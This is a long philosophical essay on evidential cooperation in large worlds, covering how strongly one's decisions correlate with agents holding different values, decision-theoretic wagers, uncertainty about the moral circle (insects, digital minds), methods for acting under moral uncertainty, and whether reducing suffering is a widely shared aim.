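*Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* argues that if there is a uniquely correct way to reason, capable agents should tend to find it, and if there isn't, successful agents should still tend to reason in similarly effective ways. Some of them would cooperate with a copy, generalise from there, and arrive at something like ECL. The post acknowledges that people dispute this and takes no position on the size of the ratio, though Chi thinks it is high enough for ECL to be worth practising. Such convergence seems more likely among civilisations that have had a long time to work out their decision theory than among people deciding on their careers.

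Averaging over his uncertainty, Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. This guess is chiefly about the upside- and downside-focused groups and does not apply to aliens or AIs. He thinks that evolved aliens probably resemble us more than AIs do, both in their minds and in the decisions they face, and that we correlate less with either group than with other humans. He would be surprised if ECL implied that we should care more than half as much about the values of random aliens as about our own.

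A ratio of 0.1 would not justify cooperating in the toy model, because cooperation would have to create about nine times as much value as defection, instead of three. In the simpler case of two equally large groups, a member of one should do the other a favour if it helps them more than ten times as much as it harms her own group, on whatever common scale they use. Such favours may well exist. Finnveden suggests that upside- and downside-focused people should look for opportunities to help each other a lot, and should avoid serving their own values in ways that considerably harm the other group's. Even a ratio of 0.1 supports the clearest cases of both, but it gives our person much less reason to spend her whole career on somebody else's priorities.

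### Why it might be low

Finnveden also explains what could make the ratio low. Most of what a person knows about how people respond to arguments for ECL comes from watching other people. Her own decision adds little to this, except evidence about how people especially similar to her respond in especially similar situations. Her exact counterparts are probably too few to matter much. But a broader class of agents may resemble her in a few important ways, which may include sharing her values.

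In a 2023 essay, Jim Buhler accepts that humans should practise ECL in theory, but argues that it should not change what they do. His example is Alice, who wants to devote her career to reducing s-risks and becomes convinced of ECL. For her decisions to be correlated with another agent's, the two need compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs from evidence, and compatible evidence. Buhler thinks that people underestimate how much this requires. Alice may respond differently to the same fact depending on her mood, or on the appearance and status of the person who tells her, so her decisions on different days may not be correlated even with each other.

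When agents do meet these conditions, he expects that it is usually because they have a common origin. He compares them to animals. If two animals look and behave exactly alike, they probably have a common ancestor, although species with different ancestors sometimes evolve to resemble each other. An agent who reasons like Alice because the same things shaped them both is also likely to have values like hers.

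Some of the agents entangled with Alice may still want different things, but Buhler doubts that she can find out what. She can't assume that they have the values typical of agents who practise ECL, because only a narrow range of histories would make an agent decide as she does, and some values may fit those histories much better than others. She could try to simulate such agents, but he thinks that accurate simulations would take enormous resources and that cruder ones would mislead her. He therefore recommends a "no-big-deal prior", under which Alice assumes that doing what she would have done without ECL best serves the compromise, until somebody gives her solid evidence to the contrary.

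Buhler warned in 2023 that he was probably asserting these views more strongly than he held them, and he has since said that DiGiovanni makes the same case better. In his 2025 post, DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which we should plausibly expect agents to correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He applies this mainly to humans and early AIs, but thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too.

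A person's values could affect her decision about ECL. Someone who wants to reduce suffering may, when considering whether to help distant art lovers, think of the suffering she would leave unrelieved. An art lover considering whether to help reduce suffering may think instead of the music that nobody would write. If such thoughts influence their decisions, each person's decision is better evidence about the decisions of people who would be moved by the same thoughts than about those of other people.

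### What each side has to assume

Fragile correlations do not in themselves imply a low ratio. If Alice's decision depends on her mood, it is also poor evidence about agents who share her values. Noise that weakened both correlations by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged, and with enough agents it would not affect what she should do. This is easy to miss in Buhler's essay because, for simplicity, he treats two agents as either entangled or not. His conclusion that Alice's counterparts mostly share her values depends on his further claim about common origins. Fragility alone would support that conclusion only if it were so extreme that no one but near-copies of Alice decided as she does.

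The no-big-deal prior isn't a cautious default either. In the toy model, if the correlation with like-minded agents stays at 0.002, cooperating when the ratio is 0 costs our person's values about $20, while defecting when the ratio is 1 costs them about $39. If she thinks the two ratios are equally likely, she should cooperate. To justify carrying on as before, she needs positive reasons to expect a low ratio, not just a lack of proof that it is high.

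Buhler's point about unknown values could hold even at a high ratio. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* replies that we can make broad guesses, for instance that agents who think about ECL usually prefer more resources to fewer. Such guesses help if the agents who correlate with us resemble other agents in these basic respects. But we can't use them to weigh one detailed set of values against another, so they give more support to actions that would suit many kinds of agents than to elaborate favours for one kind.

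Another reply is that our person can choose how abstractly to think about her decision. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* considers what would count as an analogous action when agents face very different situations. One candidate, from *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, is a commitment to cooperate with other agents who practise ECL. A suffering reducer and an art lover can face the same choice about whether to make this commitment, even if they would keep it in completely different ways. Since the choice isn't defined in terms of anyone's particular values, it should be better evidence of what agents with other values will choose than a decision about a specific project would be.

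But she has to make the decision at that level. If she first calculates how much suffering reduction she would lose, and commits only because that loss is acceptable, her decision again depends on her values. Her choice is then evidence mainly about agents who would make a similar calculation and get a similar answer.

The case for a high ratio therefore requires that many agents whose values differ from ours decide whether to cooperate through reasoning that depends little on their values. The case for a low ratio requires that values shape this reasoning, or that the same background produces both the values and the reasoning. Nobody can observe the distant agents, so the best available evidence would be how people with different values respond to the same arguments. A few upside- and downside-focused people agree about ECL, which is some evidence of this kind, but they have read the same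 papers and often know each other.

### Betting on the larger stakes

Someone who remains unsure might hope to settle the matter by weighing the stakes, as MacAskill and colleagues do for decision theory. In their main example, an altruist can take box B alone or both boxes. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor expected her to take only B, and is otherwise empty. Suppose for simplicity that the predictor never errs. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life, while under EDT, taking only B saves nine more. If the altruist has 90% credence in CDT and 10% in EDT, and weights the stakes by these credences, the two options are equally good. Now suppose that one other agent, far away, faces the same boxes and is certain to choose as she does. The stakes double to eighteen lives under EDT but remain at one under CDT, so she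 should take only B.

This assumes that a rational person should hedge between theories of rationality. In support, MacAskill and colleagues imagine that the altruist can pay $5 for a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct. Each theory implies that she should follow it at once and keep her $5, yet it seems reckless not to buy the book when lives are at stake. They also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT. But hedging requires a theory of how to act when unsure which decision theory is right, and one can be unsure about that theory too, which leads to an infinite regress. MacAskill and colleagues don't solve this problem, but defend the conditional claim that a person who should hedge should generally do as EDT recommends.

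In the toy model, cooperating causes a loss of $0.97 to our person's values, but an evidentialist expects a gain of $9.33 from it. If she hedges between decision theories, about 9% credence in evidential decision theory is enough for her to cooperate. With 100 times as many agents and the same correlations, about 0.1% is enough.

However, all of this depends on the ratio. If it is 0.1, an evidentialist expects $21.00 from defecting and only $6.57 from cooperating, so the person should defect under both EDT and CDT and has nothing to hedge. Correlated agents can even lower the stakes under EDT, as in MacAskill and colleagues' Evil Twin example. A donor faces a similar pair of boxes containing money for charity. Her twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as she does, and gives to an anti-charity. Each dollar the anti-charity receives cancels the good done by a dollar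 given to her charity. The twin therefore halves what is at stake for her under EDT but makes no difference under CDT.

Johannes Treutlein proposed a different wager in 2018. If our decisions are also evidence about what agents with different values decide, far more may depend on our decisions, so perhaps we should act as though they are such evidence. Buhler mentions this wager as a possible reason to assume that some agents who decide as we do have different values, but adds that Gloor's objections to it seemed compelling to him. He does not explain those objections.

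In the toy model, correlating with more agents raises the stakes but does not by itself favour cooperating. If the ratio is 0.2, defecting is the correct choice, because cooperating costs our person's values about $8.50 among a million agents and about $750 among 100 million with the same correlations.

Whether the wager works also depends on what she is unsure about. Suppose she is certain that her correlation with agents who share her values is 0.002, but doesn't know whether her correlation with other agents is 0.001 or zero. She should then cooperate only if she is at least about 69% confident that it is 0.001. A small chance of correlating widely is not enough, because the stakes involving like-minded agents are high in either case.

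Suppose instead she thinks all correlations may be fragile, so that either they are as in the original model or she has a correlation of only 0.00002 with agents who share her values and none with the others. Her choice matters little if correlations are fragile, so an 11% chance of the original model is enough to justify cooperating. In a much larger population, about 2% is enough. A wager can therefore answer the worry that our decisions are evidence about very few agents of any kind. It is much less effective against DiGiovanni's claim that, even if our decisions are evidence about many agents, most of this evidence concerns those who want what we want.

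### If the ratio is low

If our person concludes that her ratio is low, she may still do other value systems large favours that barely set back her own goals, but she has hardly any reason to give up suffering reduction for the sake of art. Reducing suffering directly then appeals to her because she wants less suffering, and it matters much less whether distant agents want this too.

A low ratio also removes one reason for promoting ECL, because if she does it mainly to benefit distant agents with other values, she is making a compromise for which she can expect little in return. But she may have another reason, since the AIs she influences would make their own decisions. Their decisions might correlate with those of a wider range of agents than a human's do, for instance if the AIs' reasoning depended less on their values. If the AIs' cooperation correlated with efforts elsewhere to reduce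 suffering, she would gain by her own standards, even though her career choice was poor evidence of how agents with different values would decide.

DiGiovanni's doubts about superintelligences could undermine this second reason, because AIs with a low ratio would spend resources on distant agents with little reason to expect anything in return. Our person therefore has to estimate the AIs' ratio separately from her own, and she can infer little about it from the moods and accidents that make Alice's decisions so fragile.

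## What uncertainty about the moral circle changes

So far our person has known that she wants less suffering but has been unsure how other agents decide. She may also be unsure which beings she would include in her moral circle if she thought about it for long enough, and which beings her partners include in theirs. Oesterheld says he is uncertain what he should count as morally relevant suffering in small minds such as those of insects. More thought might settle this for him, but it would tell him little about what distant partners care about, and even a complete survey of his partners would not settle what he should care about.

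Both doubts can be about facts or about values. Whether an insect feels anything when someone crushes it is a question of fact, even if nobody knows how to answer it, while whether any pain it feels matters is a question of values. Digital minds, meaning software that might have experiences, raise the same two questions.

People may disagree about whether alien animals matter morally even when the facts are clear. Oesterheld imagines a distant civilisation of billions of happy, law-abiding, art-producing aliens who look ugly to us and who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent aliens every year. Many humans would not care about this civilisation at all. Some would think very well of it because they count only the intelligent aliens, and others would think much worse of it because they also count the victims. Oesterheld guesses that many of those who care at all about ugly, distant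 aliens also care about the less intelligent ones.

### Whose judgement to use

When our person works out what would benefit a partner, she should use her own best estimate of the facts and the partner's values. Oesterheld gives the example of a thirsty woman who asks for a glass of water, not knowing that it is poisoned. Giving it to her would not serve her. If a partner ignores insects only because he wrongly believes that they feel nothing, relieving their suffering would serve him. Luca, who cares about conscious experience and thinks that computation can't produce it, may be making this mistake about digital minds. But if a partner knows that insects suffer and doesn't care, relieving their suffering doesn't benefit him, however wrong our person thinks he is.

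Oesterheld proposes that we idealise other agents' values only in ways those agents would accept. Otherwise, we could too easily assume that they would agree with us if they thought harder. He admits that he might be inclined to believe this of deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake. Perhaps they would support intervening in nature, or even destroying habitats, once they understood how much wild animals suffer. But an environmentalist could equally assume that Oesterheld would love nature if he took the time to contemplate it, and he would not want others to reinterpret his values in this way. He concedes that finding out what distant agents would accept seems very difficult. Some may not even have a single considered view, because the order in which people hear moral arguments can affect their conclusions.

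Facts and values are also hard to separate completely, because a discovery about minds could change what a person values as well as what she believes. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is sufficient for moral status, necessary for it, or neither. If everything turned out to be conscious, anyone who thinks that some things have no moral status would have to deny that consciousness is sufficient for it.

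Their review of three recent books, including Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025), illustrates how far reasonable people can disagree. If we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and many insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity, then the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects would together count for more than a thousand times as much as humanity. A different argument leads to a similar result for digital minds. If beings that can consciously deliberate as well as humans deserve at least equal rights, and AI systems will soon be such beings, humans may have to give up a great deal for them.

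Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that the principles in all three books point towards such conclusions, although the books end with more modest proposals. A reader can accept that humans are no longer at the centre of ethics, or reject the principles because she finds this absurd. So our person can't infer just from her partners' careful thought about the question that they include insects in the moral circle.

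### Problems with the term

People care about other beings to different degrees, and somebody may care more about whales than about the pigs on a nearby farm. The term "moral circle", which goes back to Peter Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*, can mislead because it suggests that each being is either inside or outside, and that concern spreads steadily outwards from those nearest to us. It is also unclear whether a person's circle depends on what she believes or on what she does, since many people sincerely think that chickens matter and eat them anyway. The compromise utility function depends on what partners would trade for what, so a partner who says that insects count, but would give up nothing for them even on reflection, adds almost nothing to the case for helping them.

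Two partners can also include the same beings in their moral circles but want conflicting things for them. In a July 2025 blog post, Schwitzgebel discusses yayflies, insects in a Ned Beauman novel that are bred to spend their few hours of adult life in intense joy. A partner who includes insects and wants as much happiness as possible might breed billions of yayflies. Our person would see no gain in this, because it relieves no suffering. A deep ecologist might also include insects but want people to leave them alone. We therefore can't work out how many partners would welcome a particular way of helping insects just by counting those who include insects.

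### How the circle enters the comparison

If our person works on suffering directly, her moral circle determines whose suffering she tries to relieve. If she wrongly leaves out digital minds, she may consider a future a success even though enormous numbers of them suffer in it. Promoting ECL lets her postpone part of the decision about whom to include, because AIs that practise ECL well could study the facts and their partners' values before acting. Direct work that would prevent suffering in many kinds of minds at once also avoids the problem.

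The moral circles of an agent's partners determine how many of them welcome what she does. If value systems with 30% of the total weight count insects and want them to suffer less, only those systems add to the score of a project to reduce insect suffering. The others may be indifferent or opposed. So a project that is excellent by her own standards can be a mediocre way to cooperate.

Her decisions may also correlate more strongly with those of agents who share her moral circle, which would give that group's values more weight. But the agents with whom she correlates most strongly need not be the ones who share her circle. Two suffering reducers who disagree about insects may reason almost identically about whether to cooperate, while a utilitarian and a deep ecologist who both care about insects may reason very differently.

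### One sample among many

Suppose someone who has worked on insect suffering for years decides, after more thought, that it doesn't matter, though her beliefs about the facts haven't changed. If she correlates equally with all her partners, the weight of each value system depends only on how many of them hold it and how powerful they are. She is one agent among an enormous number, so her change of mind makes no direct difference to the weights. Her change of mind affects the score of her work only as evidence, because she now knows of one more thoughtful agent who leaves insects out of the moral circle.

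How much this matters depends on what other evidence she has. Suppose she starts out thinking that the share of partners who include insects is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If her own view is her only evidence, Laplace's rule of succession implies that she should expect two thirds of partners to include insects if she does, and one third if she doesn't. If she also knows the considered views of 98 other agents, who are evenly split, her estimate is 50.5% if she includes insects and 49.5% if she doesn't. Her change of mind then lowers the score of an insect project by about 2%, provided that partners who leave insects out are indifferent to the project.

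So if the project was clearly the best way to raise the compromise utility function, she should continue with it. Although she no longer cares about the suffering it relieves, her continuing is evidence that agents with other moral circles relieve suffering she does care about. If she had instead learned that insects feel nothing, the project would have lost its value for every partner who wanted it to relieve suffering.

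The 98 other agents are unlikely to be a fair sample. If they are all human and have influenced one another, their views give her less evidence than 98 independent observations would, and more evidence about humans than about aliens. Her own opinion has the same limitation.

Her own circle matters for more than its value as a sample. It determines what she gains from the compromise, so if no partner can help the beings she cares about, she has no reason to take part. It also affects what she knows how to do. Oesterheld notes that giving all value systems equal weight doesn't mean she will act on them equally often, because a value system whose content is very uncertain will have little influence on her decisions. If an action might equally well please or dismay a partner, its expected effect on his utility is close to zero, whatever his weight. A suffering reducer will therefore often work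 on suffering because she understands it, though the same reasoning would favour a neighbour's values if she understood those just as well.

Some people will feel that an agent may still give extra weight to her own values, and the mathematics allows this. Oesterheld assumes that if every partner likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the compromise is a weighted sum of the partners' utility functions. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so an agent could even give all the weight to her own utility function.

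Oesterheld and Treutlein both object that partners who favour their own values miss gains from trade. Suppose one partner cares about insects and another about digital minds, and they always decide alike. Each can achieve 100 units of relief for the beings she cares about or 105 for those the other cares about. If both give their own values 10% extra weight, they count the 100 units as 110, help only the beings they care about and get 100 each. With equal weights, they would help each other and get 105 each.

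This argument relies on equal correlations. If our person correlates more strongly with agents who share her circle, the formula itself gives their values more weight, without any appeal to a right to favour them. Oesterheld leaves open whether cooperators would then form clusters of strongly correlated agents, and he considers the question especially relevant if sharing values strengthens correlation. If such clusters do form, changing her mind about insects could move her from one to another and greatly change what she should do.

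While she is undecided, her decisions may correlate best with those of other undecided agents, some of whom will end up including insects in their moral circle and some of whom won't. She then has a reason to commit to a fair compromise before she makes up her mind, since her commitment is evidence about how agents who end up on both sides will act. Oesterheld warns that investigating whether a compromise benefits one's own values before committing to it can in theory do harm. But the argument for committing early doesn't help someone who already leans strongly one way.

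### Acting while in doubt

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask how a person should act when she isn't sure which moral view is right. Their main proposals include maximising expected value across views, holding an imaginary moral parliament, and variance voting. To compare them, suppose our person is 30% confident that insects count. She can work on less painful ways of killing farmed insects, on better conditions for hens, or on a general rule that farms must limit the suffering of all the animals they keep. The amounts of relief are stipulated:

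| Project | Relief if insects count | Relief if they don't | Expected value | Score under variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed insects | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | −0.63 |
| Hens | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.26 |
| General rule | 600 | 8 | 186 | 0.37 |

To maximise expected value, she multiplies the relief in each case by its probability and adds up the results. She should then choose the insect project, as she would at any confidence above about 2%. This is the natural method if she doubts whether insects can suffer, because she has one set of values and is unsure only about a fact.

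A well-known difficulty with the method is that tiny probabilities can dominate the result. Schwitzgebel supposes that yayflies have only a 0.1% chance of being sentient, and that each would experience a millionth of the pleasure in a human life. If 100 million of them can be bred each day for the cost of sustaining one human, then over a human lifetime of 100,000 days they are worth 10,000 human lives in expected pleasure. (Schwitzgebel gives the total as 1,000, but his assumptions imply 10,000.) He suggests that readers who reject this conclusion should consider whether classical utilitarianism is mistaken.

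If she knows that insects suffer but doubts whether their suffering counts, calculating expected value also requires a common scale for the two moral views. The table assumes that a unit of relief for hens matters equally on both views. Someone who thinks only more complex minds count might consider hens' suffering a thousand times more important than the table assumes. The hen project would then be worth about 7,000, and the insect project still only 300. Neither view implies which scale is correct.

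Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a moral parliament, in which delegates represent each view in proportion to one's confidence in it and bargain over what to do. Here 30 of 100 delegates want to help insects and 70 don't count them. A simple majority would choose to help the hens. But suppose the delegates draw lots, weighted by the size of each side, if they fail to agree. The delegates for insects would then expect 307 units of relief and the others 7, each by their own standards. Under the general rule they would get 600 and 8, so both sides should accept it. The result depends on the rules of the parliament, which our person has to choose.

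Variance voting rescales each moral view's scores for her options to have the same variance, then weights the views by her confidence in them. She should again choose the general rule, though below about 24% confidence she would choose the hens, and above about 65% the insects. Oesterheld considers this approach promising for ECL and cites a proof by Cotton-Barratt that, under certain assumptions, only this method gives everyone equal voting power. A weakness is that the result depends on how she lists her options. At 25% confidence, listing the hen project twice would change her choice from the general rule to the hens.

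The same table can represent disagreement among her partners, if 30% is the share of the total weight held by value systems that count insects. With variance normalisation, the general rule is then the most cooperative project, whatever her own circle includes. Oesterheld, who doesn't believe in moral truths, uses the weights to represent other agents rather than the chance that a view is correct.

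Doubt about facts and disagreement among partners also carry different risks. If 30% of partners include insects in their moral circle, the insect project certainly benefits some partners, but if there is a 30% chance that insects suffer, the project may benefit nobody. The efforts of similar agents elsewhere don't reduce this risk much, because if insects here feel nothing, creatures like them elsewhere probably feel nothing either. Someone who only wants to maximise expected value can ignore the difference, but a more cautious person may not want to.

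### Beings who cannot be partners

Only agents who take part in the compromise get weight for their values. This excludes insects and other animals, young children, and many adults. Oesterheld imagines a philosopher who follows causal decision theory so strictly that she would defect against her own copy. Her preferences get no weight under ECL, although she is as conscious as anyone. Oesterheld would still care about her welfare, as he does about that of children and animals, but because of his own values. Among digital minds, an AI that reasons about distant agents might be a partner even if it feels nothing, while a simple program that suffers but can't reason would, like an insect, depend on the partners caring about its welfare.

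The number of these beings matters only indirectly. If there are trillions of alien animals instead of millions, partners who care about them have more at stake, but the animals themselves get no weight in the compromise. Variance normalisation then removes much of the effect of the larger stakes. A value system that counts 10¹⁹ insects gets no more influence for that reason than one that counts only humans. If some value systems hold that insects matter more than humanity, that view would therefore guide the work done for them, but not the whole compromise. Oesterheld contrasts this with forms of preference utilitarianism that count the preferences of every being that has them, in which small minds might dominate.

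One objection to ECL is that it protects the weakest least. Even among partners, how much weight a partner's values get depends on its power, and Oesterheld acknowledges that most people would consider this unethical.

A weak partner has some protection. Oesterheld describes the leader of an advanced civilisation whose advisers urge her to destroy a primitive one and take its resources. She doesn't know whether stronger civilisations exist. If her decisions correlate with those of other civilisations' leaders, sparing the weaker one is evidence that a stronger one would spare hers. But under ECL, she has a reason to consider the animals on the primitive planet only if some of her partners care about what happens to them.

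A defender of ECL can reply that it is a way of pursuing one's values, not of determining who matters. Our person's concern for insects remains part of the compromise, and partners who don't share it may relieve insects on her behalf where they can do so without giving up much. If ECL works, insects in the universe as a whole may be better off than if she had worked only for them. But the insects near her may be worse off when she turns to other projects. Beings that no partner cares about get nothing, however many there are. Even partners who do care may get little help, because some value systems are known to few others and are hard to benefit, as CLR points out in its draft on cooperation heuristics.

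One remedy is to persuade more people to care about such beings. Oesterheld supports this where it reduces local favouritism. A distant partner has no special reason to favour one country, the human species or biological minds, so people who give up these preferences come closer to wanting what outsiders want. But a rule that counts every intelligent being but no others favours humans no more than a rule that counts all beings that can suffer, and it doesn't protect the victims of the ugly aliens. The argument therefore supports concern for intelligent digital minds more clearly than concern for insects.

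Oesterheld also advises against campaigning for concern about suffering at the expense of partners' other values, such as nature or happiness. If our person does this, it is evidence that agents who care less than average about suffering campaign in the opposite direction elsewhere, and the efforts offset each other. He makes an exception for civilisations whose values are far from the average among cooperators, because moving them closer to that average may help.

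Encouraging people to reflect on their values is less partisan, and Oesterheld says he would benefit a lot if more people thought about small minds. But he suspects people favour moral reflection partly because they expect their own side to win. He also notes that moral debate can make opposing groups more extreme, so some people might end up caring even less about insects.

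## Whether reducing suffering is a widely shared aim

Partners who disagree about insects may still agree that suffering is bad. If most of them want less of it, our person can benefit many value systems by reducing suffering directly, even if no AI practises ECL.

Oesterheld thinks ECL may make widely shared values somewhat more important for everyone. He imagines people who share a few concerns, such as justice, welfare and freedom, but also have private ones, such as self-interest or loyalty to their tribe. In the compromise utility function, the private concerns together keep all the weight they had before, but each has very little by itself, and a single project can seldom satisfy many of them. Moving resources from private to shared concerns will therefore usually increase the value of this function.

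A stylised example in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* shows how much people could gain by funding a shared goal. Everyone has a utility of 1 if each person pays for something only she values, but 1,000 if they all pay for a good that everyone values. Forethought notes that this gain requires people to have both private and shared goals. Oesterheld similarly notes that an agent with only private concerns loses when resources move to shared ones, and that many people may care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold.

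### The five-fold example

Some people think that many complicated and specifically human things have to go right for a future to be good, while suffering is enough to make it bad. Finnveden mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would prefer beings with experiences not to feel pain but says the happiness he values highly is more complicated. Someone with this view may expect many more aliens to share their concern about suffering than their hopes for the future. If so, everyone could gain by putting relatively more effort into reducing suffering and less into visions that few others share.

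Finnveden compares reducing suffering with pursuing a particular conception of a good future by the number, power and correlation of the agents who share each aim. In his example, ten times as many agents share one agent's conception of suffering as share her conception of a good future, but they correlate with her only half as much on average. This makes suffering-focused work five times (10 × ½) as valuable, relative to work towards that future, as it would otherwise be.

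The assumption about correlation does much of the work here. Suppose everyone who shares her vision also shares her conception of suffering. These people are then a tenth of the larger group. Let ρ be her correlation with the other nine tenths, divided by her correlation with those who share her vision. The multiplier is then 1 + 9ρ:

| ρ | Multiplier for suffering-focused work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
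| 0.44 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 1 |

If DiGiovanni is right that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values, the true figure may be near the bottom of the table. However, the other nine tenths share one of her values, so she may correlate with them more than with agents who share none.

Finnveden says he has thought about this implication of ECL less than any other on his list, and the numbers are only an illustration. The argument compares suffering with one complicated vision of a good future. Someone who thinks happiness is as simple as suffering has no reason to expect fewer aliens to value happiness than to value reducing suffering. The argument therefore gives our person a stronger reason to prefer reducing suffering over a particular culture's art than over plain happiness.

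She has no complicated vision to give up, but the argument still matters to her. If many distant agents have other aims but also dislike suffering, her direct work benefits them too. If those agents accept the argument, they will shift some of their effort towards reducing suffering, which is what she wants.

### What moral philosophers agree on

Andrew Critch's essay *Acausal normalcy* (2023) proposes that civilisations that cannot communicate could still arrive at shared norms by reasoning about what most of them would find agreeable. He thinks moral philosophy on Earth roughly resembles this process. A commenter on the essay recalls reading many encyclopedia articles on moral philosophies and finding that none of them disfavoured reducing suffering, except perhaps in narrow cases such as retribution. Every other norm was either very specific or unwelcome to some philosophy. The commenter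 tentatively guessed that the most cooperative actions reduce suffering without complicated trade-offs against other values.

The commenter also suggests that a being much smaller than its environment probably has to learn, so learning through reward and punishment may be common among all sorts of beings. If so, the values of increasing happiness and reducing suffering may be common too. This argument supports both values equally, so it doesn't favour our person's aim of reducing suffering over the aim of creating happy lives.

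Human moral philosophy is limited evidence about what other civilisations value. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* expects some parallels between human ethics and the norms of distant civilisations, but thinks that human ethics probably contains biases specific to our species and its circumstances. For example, most civilisations might have a norm against logarithmic spirals for some reason we haven't discovered. Such a norm would not make suffering less unpopular, but it would mean that reducing suffering could be a minor aim for most civilisations, even if it looks universal from Earth.

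### From my pain to everyone's

Even if every being in the universe wanted to avoid its own suffering, it would not follow that any of them wanted all suffering to end. A fox and the rabbit it catches both want "less suffering" in a sense, but each wants it for itself.

An agent who cares only about its own pain gets nothing from what our person does on Earth, because she cannot reach the agent and it doesn't care what happens to anyone here. Its dislike of pain, however intense, therefore adds nothing to the score of her work. The argument from learning shows at most that many beings have this self-regarding aim.

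Some agents will also care about the suffering of others. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, for example innocent ones who can return a favour. He cites research on the evolution of cooperation, which can explain why a social animal might come to care about its companions. That research gives less reason to expect concern for beings who could never do anything in return.

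A moral argument might extend concern about suffering to distant strangers. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks readers to imagine walking past a house where someone is in torment and being able to relieve it at no risk to themselves. Most would struggle to think of anything more important to do. He then asks why it should matter who is suffering or how far away they are. If this argument is sound, agents everywhere have a reason to want less suffering everywhere. But the score depends on what partners want, including what they would want after reflection that they themselves accept. Many humans sympathise with the person in the house but never extend that concern to distant strangers, and some still wouldn't after careful thought.

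### From disapproval to priority

When people say that suffering is bad, they may mean only that it counts against a plan, other things being equal. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) uses "lying is bad" in this limited sense. Someone who accepts that claim counts a lie against a plan but may still think the plan is worth carrying out. Similarly, a person can sincerely think that suffering is bad and still give reducing it a low priority compared with beauty, knowledge or the growth of her civilisation.

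The claim that no moral philosophy disprefers reducing suffering is even weaker, because it allows for philosophies that are indifferent to it. Our person's work is neither bad nor good by the standards of such a philosophy, so it could meet no opposition anywhere and still score close to zero.

The five-fold example accounts for how many agents share an aim and how strongly they correlate, but not for how much each of them gains. If agents who want to reduce suffering gain only a fifth as much from work on that aim as agents who share the complicated vision gain from work on that vision, the five-fold advantage disappears. This could easily happen if most agents dislike suffering mildly and care intensely about something else.

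Resources used to reduce suffering could usually have achieved something else, so an agent who has no objection to less suffering may still object to giving up the alternative. The commenter explicitly excludes such cases when guessing which actions are most cooperative. The guess covers many improvements that need few resources, but usually not plans that would change how a whole civilisation uses its resources.

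Oesterheld thinks utilitarians are extreme because they care only about welfare, whereas most agents who practise ECL presumably care about many other things too. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering is even more extreme. Many partners may share her concern, but few are likely to rank it above everything else.

### Whose suffering

Two civilisations could agree that suffering is bad even if each was thinking only of its own members. *Schelling Goodness* illustrates how a general question can hide such a difference. The essay asks what answer very diverse civilisations would give to a moral question if they were all trying to give the same answer without communicating. Similarly, two friends who have to meet in Paris without arranging a place will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower.

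The essay concludes that most civilisations would call stealing bad, because a civilisation functions poorly if nobody can rely on keeping resources. But it defines stealing to exclude stable predation and parasitism, so that most civilisations could accept the norm. An equally acceptable norm about suffering might need the same exclusion, and it would then not cover much of the suffering of animals.

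A commenter on *Schelling Goodness* objects that a civilisation which happily steals from outsiders would find it unnatural to ask whether stealing in general is good or bad. Its members would split the question in two, expecting more agreement that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. *Schelling Goodness* answers a similar objection by arguing that such a civilisation could recognise the general norm without following it. That may be enough to predict the civilisation's answer, but it isn't enough for ECL, because a partner who recognises a norm against cruelty to outsiders but doesn't care about them gains nothing when our person prevents such cruelty.

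Oesterheld thinks most people in Western countries would favour abolishing bullfighting, but that most do not care enough about animals to become vegetarians. His impressions suggest that concern for outsiders often exists but is weak. If distant partners are similar, they will welcome relief for animals when it requires little sacrifice, but will want our person to stop providing it well before she would choose to.

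### Evidence from humans

Oesterheld uses Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral foundations as some evidence of which moral concerns are common among humans. The theory divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Liberals tend to emphasize care and fairness, while conservatives tend to value all five, so both groups object to harm. What people are loyal to, defer to and hold sacred also varies from tribe to tribe. For example, American conservatives who value loyalty do not generally want Iranian protesters to be loyal to Iran's government. A distant agent who values loyalty would therefore gain little if people here became more loyal to their own leaders, whereas the value of relieving pain does not depend on the sufferer's tribe.

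However, someone can score highly on care and still want to create many happy lives, so care doesn't measure how people weigh suffering against happiness. Oesterheld also mentions provisional research suggesting that people mainly hope the inhabitants of distant societies are benevolent, warm and moral. This research is closer to the question that ECL raises, because our person needs to know what agents want for places those agents will never visit. But a benevolent society could still contain much suffering that its members failed to notice or couldn't prevent.

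In population ethics, the Asymmetry is the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create miserable lives but no strong moral reason to create happy ones. Vinding calls it widely shared and quotes Jan Narveson: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Someone who accepts this has less to lose than a classical utilitarian if the future contains fewer people. Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian who gave happiness and suffering equal weight, so at least one person has come to give suffering more weight after reflection. Others have considered the same arguments and kept their views.

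People who strongly prefer to avoid suffering might still not prioritise reducing it. Vinding describes a future population of 10³² in which 99.999999% live extremely happy lives and the remaining 10²⁴ live in extreme suffering, which is about a hundred million happy lives for each miserable one. A person who requires a million happy lives to make up for one miserable life gives much more weight to suffering, but she would still approve of this future. Vinding doubts that anything could justify suffering on that scale. A survey that measured only the ratio people demand could therefore find a large asymmetry without showing whether they would support his priorities or those of someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people.

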